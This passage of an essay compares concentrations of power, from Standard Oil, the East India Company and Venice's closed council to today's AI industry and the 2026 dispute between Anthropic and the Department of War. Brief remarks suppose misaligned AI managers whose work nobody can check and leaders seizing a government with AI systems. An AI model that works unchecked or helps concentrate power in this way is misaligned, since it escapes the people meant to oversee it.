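But the owners' wealth is a poor measure of competition, since shareholders can also gain when companies become more productive. In an example from the same article, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary had developed thermal cracking, which more than doubled the gasoline from a barrel of crude. Headquarters thought it foolhardy to build the process at full scale, and he got permission only after the subsidiary became independent. The other successor companies later copied the process, and outside competitors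 could also license it.

The successors also became rivals as they expanded from their original territories into one another's markets over the following decades. Half a century later, eight of them ranked among the eighteen largest American oil companies. The court had replaced one headquarters with many, which probably mattered more in the long run than the immediate change in market shares.

Oil companies could get around Standard by using new fields, whereas rivals of the telephone company AT&T had no practical way around its local lines. New microwave technology allowed companies such as MCI to build long-distance networks, but they still needed those lines to reach most customers. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, AT&T gave up its local networks, so the companies running them no longer had a long-distance business to favour. This separation did not last in its original form,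 as one of the local companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### Rising concentration and falling leaders

Large companies' share of the American economy grew after Standard's decline. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to estimate that share. Since the early 1930s, the top 1% of corporations have increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97%, and the top 0.1% have increased theirs from 47% to 88%. The largest companies' shares of sales and income also rose.

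Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that. Recent events such as the growth of the internet therefore can't fully explain the rise. Economies of scale fit the long-run pattern well, since concentration rose more in industries with higher fixed costs.

Concentration can rise while individual leaders fall because the statistics group companies by size, not by name. If a new company overtakes the old leader and becomes even larger than the leader was, concentration rises even though the old leader has lost its position. At the ten-year half-life found for listed companies, about 2 of every 1,000 companies listed in 1931 would still have a separate listing in 2018. Large companies tend to last longer, so the number among the leaders is probably higher, but most of today's largest companies are not those of 1931. Big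 companies as a group have stayed dominant longer than almost any one of them, much as rule by emperors outlasted each Chinese dynasty.

In recent years the top 0.1% has included thousands of corporations, so these figures don't show that a few companies control the economy. Studies of only the largest 20 or so tend to find weaker trends. Kwon and colleagues also warn that their figures do not measure market power. For example, a national chain that opens in a town with one local shop raises national concentration but gives people in that town more choice. Profits as a share of sales showed no long-run rise over the century, though we would expect one if market power had grown as steadily as concentration.

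### From market power to political influence

A dominant company could become harder to displace if it used its profits to gain political influence. *Market Power and Distorted Democracy in the Progressive Era* (Scheve, Serlin and White, 2026) tested this using records of individual American steel furnaces between 1880 and 1916. The three largest steel companies increased their share of national capacity from 11% in 1880 to 56% in 1901, the year a merger created US Steel.

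The researchers measured concentration in each county with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of companies' squared percentage shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. They multiplied the index by the county's total steel capacity, because one small furnace in a rural county would otherwise have looked as powerful as a giant steelworks. They then compared changes within counties, allowing for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

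Where steel companies gained market power, fewer people voted, and those who did gave more support to left-wing parties that wanted workplace protections and limits on monopolies. But support for these reforms did not change among members of Congress from those areas, so the gap between voters and their representatives widened.

Scheve and colleagues propose three reasons concentration might have this effect. When profits are large, workers can demand more and companies have more to lose. Companies can also use those profits to intimidate voters or fund friendly candidates. And a company with most of the market gets most of the benefit from blocking a reform, whereas a small company would rather let its competitors pay for the campaign.

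The study is fairly strong evidence for one industry in one period, when an employer could threaten to dismiss workers for how they voted. It is weaker evidence about companies whose customers and employees live all over the world. Research on modern lobbying is mixed. Scheve and colleagues cite one study that found large, lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, and another that covered almost two decades and found no clear link between lobbying and concentration. Political influence also failed to save Standard Oil, whose size made it a target for both parties in the 1888 election.

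### Why companies stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic explanation for why one company doesn't take over the whole economy, despite the advantages of size. Companies exist because using a market has costs, such as those of finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. A company grows as long as it can organise another task more cheaply than it could buy it from someone else, and stops when doing the task itself would cost as much as buying it.

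Some of these management costs come from the difficulty of collecting and processing information. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, so no central planner can collect it. Herbert Simon added that people can process only a limited amount of the information they have. If each layer of management passes on 90% of what the layer above needs to know, only 59% reaches the head of the company after five layers.

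Companies also face agency costs because employees and owners want different things. Managers may hide bad news, build up their own departments or avoid risky projects, and owners have to pay for supervision and incentives.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken both information limits. In its model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who each run something like a café. The paper compares ownership of the cafés by headquarters with ownership by the managers, and judges each arrangement by how strongly it encourages people to invest time and money in the business.

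Central ownership lets headquarters coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the value of a manager's investment by a factor λ. Local ownership gives a manager something to fall back on if she stops working with headquarters. The model uses α for the share of her investment's value that she could get alone. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her incentive to invest is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive if

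λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get 20% of the value on her own, coordination would have to make her investment more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better overall even when λ is somewhat below 1.6.

The result changes if the manager's knowledge exists only in her head. Headquarters then gets nothing from owning a café without her, the gains from coordination disappear, and local ownership is better. This formalizes Hayek's argument. AI could reverse the result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, for example by learning a neighbourhood's tastes from sales records.

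A second version of the model deals with Simon's limit. If there are N cafés and headquarters can only process information about K of them, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

For central control to be worthwhile with 100 cafés and the same α of 20%, coordination would have to multiply the value of investment by about 6 if headquarters could handle 20 cafés, but by only 1.2 if it could handle all 100. So an AI system that helps headquarters process more information could make central control worthwhile even if coordination becomes no more valuable.

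Older information technology has had some of these effects. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, links information technology to larger companies and more concentrated industries, and its statistical tests suggest that the link is causal.

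In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that AI could have the opposite effect. He points out that headquarters often has the knowledge that is hardest to put into words, such as how to run a supply chain or a marketing campaign. If AI made that knowledge available to everyone, a café owner might no longer need a chain to provide it. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

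Both effects could happen at once. Goldfarb gives the example of online marketplaces such as Amazon's, where millions of small sellers make their own decisions but use the marketplace's tools for payments and delivery. There are more independent businesses, but they all depend on one company that can change its fees or promote its own products. Independent oil refiners had much the same problem with the railways.

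More central control inside companies doesn't have to mean fewer companies, either. If every café chain gets the same AI, each may run its shops more tightly while competing as hard as before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list cases where local decisions would still be better, such as unusual situations with little data, tasks that can't wait for a distant computer, and decisions that only people may legally make.

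Agency costs could also fall, but only if AI managers are aligned, because they would have no careers to protect. A company run by misaligned AI systems would have a worse agency problem than one run by human managers, since nobody at headquarters could check all the systems' work.

### The AI industry, layer by layer

AI companies depend on one another much as oil companies did. Chip makers supply data centres, developers use the data centres to train and run models, and other companies build products on those models. Each layer has different barriers to entry, so a single measure of concentration for the whole AI industry would be misleading.

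Nvidia's dominance in AI chips comes partly from network effects, because programmers have written a great deal of software for its chips. Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips, the kind of new competition that weakened Standard Oil. But most designers of advanced chips still need TSMC to make them, so more competition in design doesn't remove the bottleneck in manufacturing. Building a competing factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years.

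**Data centres.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control most AI computing capacity, but none has a share close to the one Standard Oil had in refining, and a developer who dislikes one company's terms can try another. The risk is greater when a data centre's owner also has a stake in AI models. Google develops its own, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a company could give the models it has a stake in cheaper or earlier access to computing power, as the railways gave Standard Oil cheaper transport.

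**Frontier models.** The most advanced models have strong economies of scale, because training one is very expensive and each use costs little. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. If it grew fourfold a year and the price of computing power halved every two years, the cost of a leading training run would rise about 2.8 times each year, or more than twentyfold in three years, and few companies can raise enough money to cover that increase.

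Even so, the lead has changed often, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the strongest model at some point since 2023. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these have repeatedly matched the leaders' earlier models. Goldfarb expects competition to limit developers' power over their customers as long as several competing models exist, and thinks open models would add to that competition.

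Fast imitation makes a lead less valuable, but it can also reduce the number of companies able to compete for it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and customers stop paying extra for it once a free model catches up. If that takes a year, the developer needs to earn about $83 million a month above its running costs to break even. If it takes three months, the developer needs about $333 million a month. Only a company with very many customers, or with investors willing to accept losses, can keep training such models. The lead could therefore change often but only among a handful of companies, which would all keep paying the same suppliers of chips and data centres.

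**Applications.** Starting a business that uses AI is much cheaper than training a leading model, and customers already exist. Goldfarb reports that 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. But if a company's product relies on someone else's model, the supplier can raise prices or launch a competing product. The company's position is strongest if it can switch models easily and has something the supplier lacks, such as its customers' private data or their trust.

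A company that dominates one layer may try to enter another by buying a company there. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Authorities can block a purchase more easily than they can reverse one, because reversing it requires separating staff, technology and contracts that the buyer has already combined.

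As with Standard Oil in 1911, new technology had begun to weaken Google's search business before an American court acted against it. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. When he chose the remedy in 2025, AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, and this was one reason he gave for not forcing Google to sell its Chrome browser. He did ban exclusive distribution deals, including deals for Google's AI assistant. Unlike Standard Oil, Google was also one of the leading developers of the new technology.

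Standard Oil lost ground partly because it couldn't build pipelines fast enough, took little interest in Texas oil, and turned down a better way to make gasoline. A dominant company with advanced AI might avoid such mistakes by noticing new markets sooner and testing more ideas. After an intelligence explosion, rivals might never catch up with its models. Until then, a lead in chips and data centres is likely to last longer than a lead in models, because a rival can train a competing model in months but needs years to build a chip factory.

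## Companies that governed territory, and how states took control

Company-states were chartered companies that governed territory, with their own subjects, courts, taxes and armies. Standard Oil, which came later, could bargain with railways and legislators but had none of these. The most powerful company-state was the English East India Company, which ruled much of India for about a century until the British state took over its government in 1858.

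### How the East India Company became a government

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. A voyage to Asia and back could take two years and might end in shipwreck, so few merchants would pay for one if competitors could follow and drive down the price of pepper. The Crown couldn't afford such voyages itself, but granting the monopoly cost it nothing, and it could charge customs duties on the cargoes.

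At this stage the Company mainly needed the state to keep other English merchants out, but it later needed permission to fight and govern. Charles II's 1661 charter allowed it to build forts and make war on non-Christian rulers, and in 1668 he handed it Bombay for a rent of £10 a year. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was already a government in its early settlements, where it ran courts and collected taxes.

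But these settlements were small, and the Company was no match for a strong Asian state. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon. The Company's position improved after 1707, when the empire began to break up and provincial governors became nearly independent. From the 1740s the Company fought the French in southern India and built up a force of sepoys, Indian soldiers with European training.

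In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with Company troops, but he also needed Royal Navy ships and soldiers from the king's army. At Plassey in June 1757, he had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Most of the nawab's army did not fight, because Clive had secretly promised to put one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, on the throne. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. After Clive won, Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

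The Company won another victory in 1764, at Buxar, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Clive told the directors to expect 25 million rupees the following year. From this he subtracted 2.6 million for the emperor, 4.2 million for the nawab, and 6 million for the costs of government and the army in peacetime, which left 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million.

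The Company could now use taxes to pay soldiers, and use the soldiers to conquer more land that it could tax. By the first half of the nineteenth century its army had grown to roughly 250,000 men, most of them Indian, and was larger than Britain's peacetime army. But the Company still relied on the Royal Navy to protect its ships and on British law to protect its monopoly.

### How Parliament took control

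Most of Clive's surplus never appeared. Wars cost more than he expected, Company officials enriched themselves, and a famine in 1769–70 killed, by most estimates, millions of people in Bengal. Meanwhile, the Company had raised its dividend to 12.5%, and since 1767 it had owed the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping its Indian revenue.

In June 1772 a London bank failed and set off a credit crisis. The East India Company had warehouses full of unsold tea and depended on short-term loans from the Bank of England, which refused to lend it more. Although the Company had an army and collected taxes in Bengal, it had to ask Parliament for a rescue.

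Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India. This supervision was weak, partly because letters between India and London took about six months, so even the directors often learned of a war long after it had started.

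The Company could still resist tighter control. In 1783 the House of Commons voted to put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament, but the Company campaigned against the bill, and the House of Lords rejected it under pressure from George III. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 was a compromise. A new Board of Control could direct the Company's political and military decisions, while the directors kept control of its trade and most appointments. The Company also needed help competing with smugglers who undercut its tea sales, and that year Parliament cut the tax on tea from 119% to 12.5%.

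By 1813 the Company needed Parliament to renew its charter, which now ran for twenty years at a time. Its conquests had left it deep in debt, and merchants and manufacturers outside London wanted access to its markets. Parliament renewed the charter but opened the India trade to other British merchants, and let the Company keep its monopoly only on tea and on trade with China. The renewal act also stated that the Crown had sovereignty over the Company's territories.

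At the next renewal, in 1833, Parliament ended the remaining monopoly and told the Company to stop trading altogether. The Company continued to govern India, now as a contractor for the state, and its shareholders received an annual dividend of 10.5% from Indian taxes.

The Company lost control of its main army in 1857, when most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal force rebelled or broke up. It needed large numbers of British troops to defeat the uprising, so the state had little reason to keep governing through a company. An Act of 1858 transferred its territories and armed forces to the Crown.

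The East India Company's army could defeat Indian rulers, but it never gave the Company much leverage over Parliament. The soldiers were months away by sea, while the Company's directors, warehouses and creditors were in London, so the Company couldn't stop Parliament from voting to take away its income.

After Company rule ended in 1858, the British government ruled India until 1947, and Indians still could not vote it out. Lord Canning, the last governor-general under the Company, stayed on as the first viceroy, and the Company's old directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister for India.

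### Why company-states rose and disappeared

The Dutch East India Company had sovereign powers from the beginning. The Dutch parliament, the States General, created it in 1602 by merging several competing companies, and authorised it to build forts, hire soldiers and make treaties in Asia. It used these powers much sooner than its English rival did. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's main source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants.

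The Dutch East India Company declined along with its state, whereas the English company lost power to a state that was growing stronger. The Dutch company's directors came from the same merchant families that ran Dutch cities, so the state seldom tried to restrain it. But the Dutch Republic became too weak to protect it. The company lost many ships in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784, which also left it with debts it could not repay. After a French invasion in 1795, a new Dutch government took the company over and let its charter expire at the end of 1799. Both companies' colonies passed to governments, and most of what is now Indonesia remained under Dutch rule until the 1940s.

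In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman argue that European rulers wanted a share of distant trade but lacked the money and officials to pursue it, so they gave some of their powers to companies that could raise private capital. Permanent capital and salaried managers let these companies plan decades ahead, while a single expedition had to pay its backers as soon as it returned.

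Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states declined when governments became able to do the same work, and when people came to see war and government as public responsibilities. Many company-states also spent more on governing than they earned from it. European states revived the idea in Africa in the late nineteenth century, mostly with poor results. The British South Africa Company governed what is now Zimbabwe until 1923 without paying its shareholders a dividend.

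One explanation is that a company gains sovereign powers when a state wants something done that it can't do itself, and loses them once the state can do it. Advanced AI fits the first half of this explanation, because governments want it and private companies make the leading models.

### AI companies compared with the East India Company

AI companies lack most of the powers that made the East India Company a government.

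| | East India Company, about 1800 | Leading AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A charter that Parliament renewed every 20 years | Ordinary company law, with no expiry date |
| Armed force | Its own army and warships | None |
| Main income | Taxes and a trade monopoly | Customers and investors |
| Information | Knew more about India than ministers did | Know more about their models than ministers do |
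| What the home state would lose without them | The administration of Bengal and much of the tea trade | The best models, unless a competitor's are as good |

The difference in sources of income matters as much as the lack of an army. A farmer in Bengal had to pay the Company's taxes whatever he thought of it, but a business that dislikes one AI developer can usually buy from another. An AI company would come closer to taxing people if everyone had to use its models and nobody could copy them. A few companies hold high shares of chips and computing capacity, which gives them more of this kind of power than model developers have.

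AI companies are in one way harder to control than the East India Company was. They have no charter that expires, so they don't periodically need the legislature's permission to continue. But a government can reach their offices, staff and data centres within hours, and can change the law whenever it has the votes.

They also have an advantage in information, since a developer can test a model for months before any official hears of it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, before releasing it to anyone outside the company. The briefing was voluntary, as it was when the East India Company's directors shared their letters from India with the government before the Act of 1773 required it.

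### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, a dispute began between the AI company Anthropic and its own government. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense) use its Claude models without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest record of the facts.

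American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department. The agreement prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

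On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

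Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. It said the designation was punishment for its public criticism. Seventeen former national security officials later supported Anthropic in court, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. They argued that no developer could promise to keep its products safe if the government could blacklist companies for any safeguard it disliked.

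The government held that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the military fights. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military can't plan with confidence if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool.

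The fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation had little technical basis. The California court found that once Anthropic has delivered a model for military use, it can't change the model, switch it off or see what users type. Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, and nothing in the software enforced them.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. But she said the Department was free to choose another supplier.

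On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the second designation by two votes to one. This designation was made under a different law. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority decided that a supplier could therefore be a risk without intending harm, and that the Department had acted because of Anthropic's rejection of a contract term rather than its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

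The courts also read some of the evidence differently. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied partly on a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department he did not object to Claude being used in the operation at issue in her case.

Both rulings remained in effect in November, so the wider boycott was still illegal, but the Department could exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely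 because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### Who could compel whom

Neither side forced the other to accept its terms. The Department removed Anthropic as a supplier but did not get Claude without the two restrictions, and it had not carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept the restrictions but lost military business, and it told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing.

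Both sides could walk away because they had alternatives. Anthropic had many other customers. Hegseth told the company that the Department had plenty of other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department around the time the Department broke with Anthropic.

Suppose the best model is worth $10 billion a year to a military and the second best is worth $9 billion. Excluding the best supplier would cost the military $1 billion a year, which it may accept to avoid conditions it dislikes. If the second-best model were worth only $2 billion, exclusion would cost $8 billion a year, and the military would have a much stronger reason to accept the conditions or force the company to drop them.

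A larger lead would therefore give an AI company more power in negotiations but also make it a more likely target for a government takeover. Similarly, Parliament interfered far more in the East India Company's affairs after the company conquered Bengal than when it mostly bought pepper and cloth.

The government showed signs of wanting Anthropic's technology despite the designation. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Federal agencies later began using Mythos. In November, Michael said on television that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. However, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that American forces had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

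Compulsion would also have limits. A government could seize a finished model and keep using it, since a deployed model doesn't change by itself. But it would need researchers to train the next one, and they could resign or do poor work. This limit would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Do technology companies rival states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies have become powers in their own right, because they set the rules of a digital world that governments don't fully control. One of his examples is that Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts in January 2021. In a later case, from 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

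Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states still hold the powers that matter most, such as control of territory and the use of force. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had hundreds of millions of users but could not overrule the regulators.

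The Anthropic dispute supports Walt more than Bremmer. The company resisted one part of the American government mainly with the help of another, the courts. Its contract restricted the military only because courts enforce contracts, and the boycott ended only because officials obeyed a judge. A company that had its own army and collected its own taxes would not have needed that protection.

Whether a company can overpower a state depends on which state it faces. The East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal but never came close to defeating Britain. An American AI company has little chance of overpowering the United States, but a small country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on that company's models may have to accept the company's terms. The country could threaten to close its market, but that market might be worth very little to the company. A competing supplier or the American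 government might protect the country better.

Bremmer's thesis would become much stronger if AI gave companies powers they now lack, such as the ability of a company's leaders to seize a government using AI systems in place of soldiers and officials. At present, the more likely threat to a leading AI company's independence is its own state. If the United States took over such a company, the company would no longer rival the government, but the government would have the company's models as well as the army, the police and the power to tax.

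## How ruling groups shut out rivals

People who control a government can use it to decide who else may hold office and who may get rich. The merchants of Venice did both. Long-distance trade had brought new families into the city's politics for about three centuries before the leading families shut out newcomers. Puga and Trefler traced this change in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, using surviving records of councils, contracts and marriages.

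### How Venice closed its Great Council

Venice's head of state was the doge. Every doge between 810 and 1032 had a family tie to another doge, and most came from three families. Trade weakened these families' hold on the office. After the Byzantine Empire retook the eastern Mediterranean sea lanes in the 960s, many more Venetians grew rich from voyages to Constantinople and the Levant. In 1032 a silk merchant became doge, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors. In 1172 a mob murdered a doge whose fleet had returned from a disastrous expedition, and the leading merchants set up a parliament, the Great Council. Within twenty years the doge could do almost nothing without the council's approval.

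A contract called the colleganza helped poorer Venetians become merchants. An investor who stayed at home put up the money, and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad. The investor usually took three-quarters of the profit and bore any loss, so the traveller needed neither savings nor collateral. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a slave, sailed to Constantinople under one of these contracts in 1199. By 1207 he held public office there and was financing other people's voyages.

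Newly rich families won seats in the Great Council, often at the expense of older ones. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from its membership lists for 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the end, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Families dropped out at a rate of 1.2% a year in this period, at which half of them would be gone in about 57 years. After the council closed, the rate fell to 0.14% a year, at which losing half would take nearly 500 years.

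Venice's established families tried four times to change the council's election rules before they succeeded in February 1297. Under the new rules, men who had sat in the council in the previous four years could return with the votes of only 12 of the 40 members of a committee that older families controlled. Outsiders faced much higher barriers. Later laws tightened the rules, and from 1323 a man could sit in the council only if his father and grandfather had.

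Puga and Trefler use a simple model to explain the timing. Closing the council hurts people of middling wealth who hope to get in, so they may revolt. Let H be the share of the population that is rich, M the share of middling wealth, and β the extra strength that the rich get from controlling the state's armed force. The rich can close the council safely once

βH ≥ M

Suppose a revolt succeeds only when the middle group is more than twice the size of the rich group. If 15% of people are rich and 40% are in the middle, a revolt would succeed. If trade then makes another 5% of the population rich and the middle shrinks to 35%, a revolt would fail. So trade could first open up politics and later create a group strong enough to close it.

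The closure still met resistance. Armed conspirators got into the council chamber in 1300, and a larger uprising in 1310 nearly succeeded, though historians disagree about how far the closure motivated it. The nobles responded by creating the Council of Ten, a secretive security body that soon had its own police. They also admitted potential opponents, so the Great Council grew from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure.

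With these families on their side, the nobles restricted trade as well. In the 1320s the state took over the galleys that carried the most valuable cargoes, and only nobles could bid to operate them. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

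That last drop is less certain than it looks, because all 34 contracts came from one notary. Commoners had appeared in 7 of his 44 contracts from the years just before 1324, and a fall to 1 in 34 would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The galley law is better evidence, because it clearly defined who could bid.

Power then became concentrated in a smaller group of nobles. Galleys were expensive, so families pooled their money through marriage alliances, and by 1500 three brothers owned every share in two of the three galleys on one route. The families that had joined during the closure never became important in these alliances. Many nobles were poor by then, and the council reserved government jobs for them, partly to keep them from rebelling.

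The closed council lasted 500 years. Its members had largely prevented internal rebellion, but they could not stop a stronger foreign army. In May 1797, with Napoleon's troops at the edge of the lagoon, the Great Council voted to abolish itself.

### When citizens gain formal power

The Venetian nobles kept power by changing the law in their favour, but an elite can sometimes keep power even when the law changes against it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain this with a model that separates formal power, such as the right to vote, from actual power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the model in its background paper for the economics prize that both men shared that year.

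Suppose 1,000 landowners employ 100,000 workers, who each produce $100 worth of crops a year. If the landowners have to compete for workers, each worker earns the full $100. If the landowners can impose repressive rules, such as a ban on changing employers, output falls to $90 per worker and each worker gets only $54. Each worker loses $46 a year, but each landowner gains $3,600.

Every year, the side with more power chooses that year's economic rules and the next year's political system. Landowners can buy power with bribes, lobbying or armed gangs. Workers could do the same, but each has so little at stake that none of them pays. They depend instead on their numbers, which help them more in years when they manage to organise, and those years are hard to predict. Having the vote adds a fixed amount, η, to their power.

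A landowner keeps spending until another dollar would no longer raise the chance of victory by enough to pay for itself. Victory is worth the same whether the country is currently a democracy or a dictatorship, so landowners aim for the same chance of winning in both. In a democracy they must first cancel out the workers' boost. If there are M landowners and each dollar buys φ units of power, each landowner's spending u is

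u(democracy) = u(dictatorship) + η / (φM)

If the workers' vote is worth as much as $100,000 a year of landowners' spending, each of the 1,000 landowners spends an extra $100 a year. The chance of repressive rules is then exactly what it was before the workers could vote.

The offset is complete only if money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If it buys less, workers gain something from the vote, but the landowners still win back part of what they lost. A larger boost for the workers can backfire, because landowners then have more to fear from democracy and spend more to prevent it. But if the boost is large enough, the landowners may give up, and democracy can become permanent.

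Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a case in which abolishing democracy is harder than bending its economic rules. Democracy may then survive long, while repressive rules become even more likely than under dictatorship. They call this "captured democracy".

Their main example is the American South. After the Civil War, enslaved people became free and the men among them gained the vote. But the South kept its large plantations and low-paid, poorly educated workforce, and stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. After Northern troops left, the landed elite kept actual power through violence, intimidation and limits on workers' movement. It used that power to win back formal power, and Southern states took the vote away from most black citizens. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

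In the model, the elite always consists of the same people. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that it therefore can't explain countries such as Bolivia and Mexico, where new elites replaced the old ones and copied their worst practices. It also leaves out foreign powers and disagreements within the elite.

AI could raise φ, the amount of power each dollar buys, by making surveillance and propaganda cheaper. In the model, a higher φ raises the elite's chance of control. But AI might also help citizens organise, which is a matter of luck in the model.

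### Why ruling parties outlast strongmen

Conflict within the elite has brought down more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

A dictator needs allies and promises them a share of power, but no court will enforce that promise. The allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. Because he can build up power in secret, they may try to overthrow him by mistake when he has kept his promise. Svolik argues that regular committee meetings and clear rules help both sides because they make it easier for the allies to see whether the dictator is keeping his promise. These institutions work only while the allies could still remove him,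 and they become a formality if he gets away with enough power grabs.

A ruling party also gives its members reasons to stay loyal. They do dull or unpaid work when they are young and get good jobs and privileges later. An official who has spent twenty years working towards a promotion would lose the reward for that work if the regime fell.

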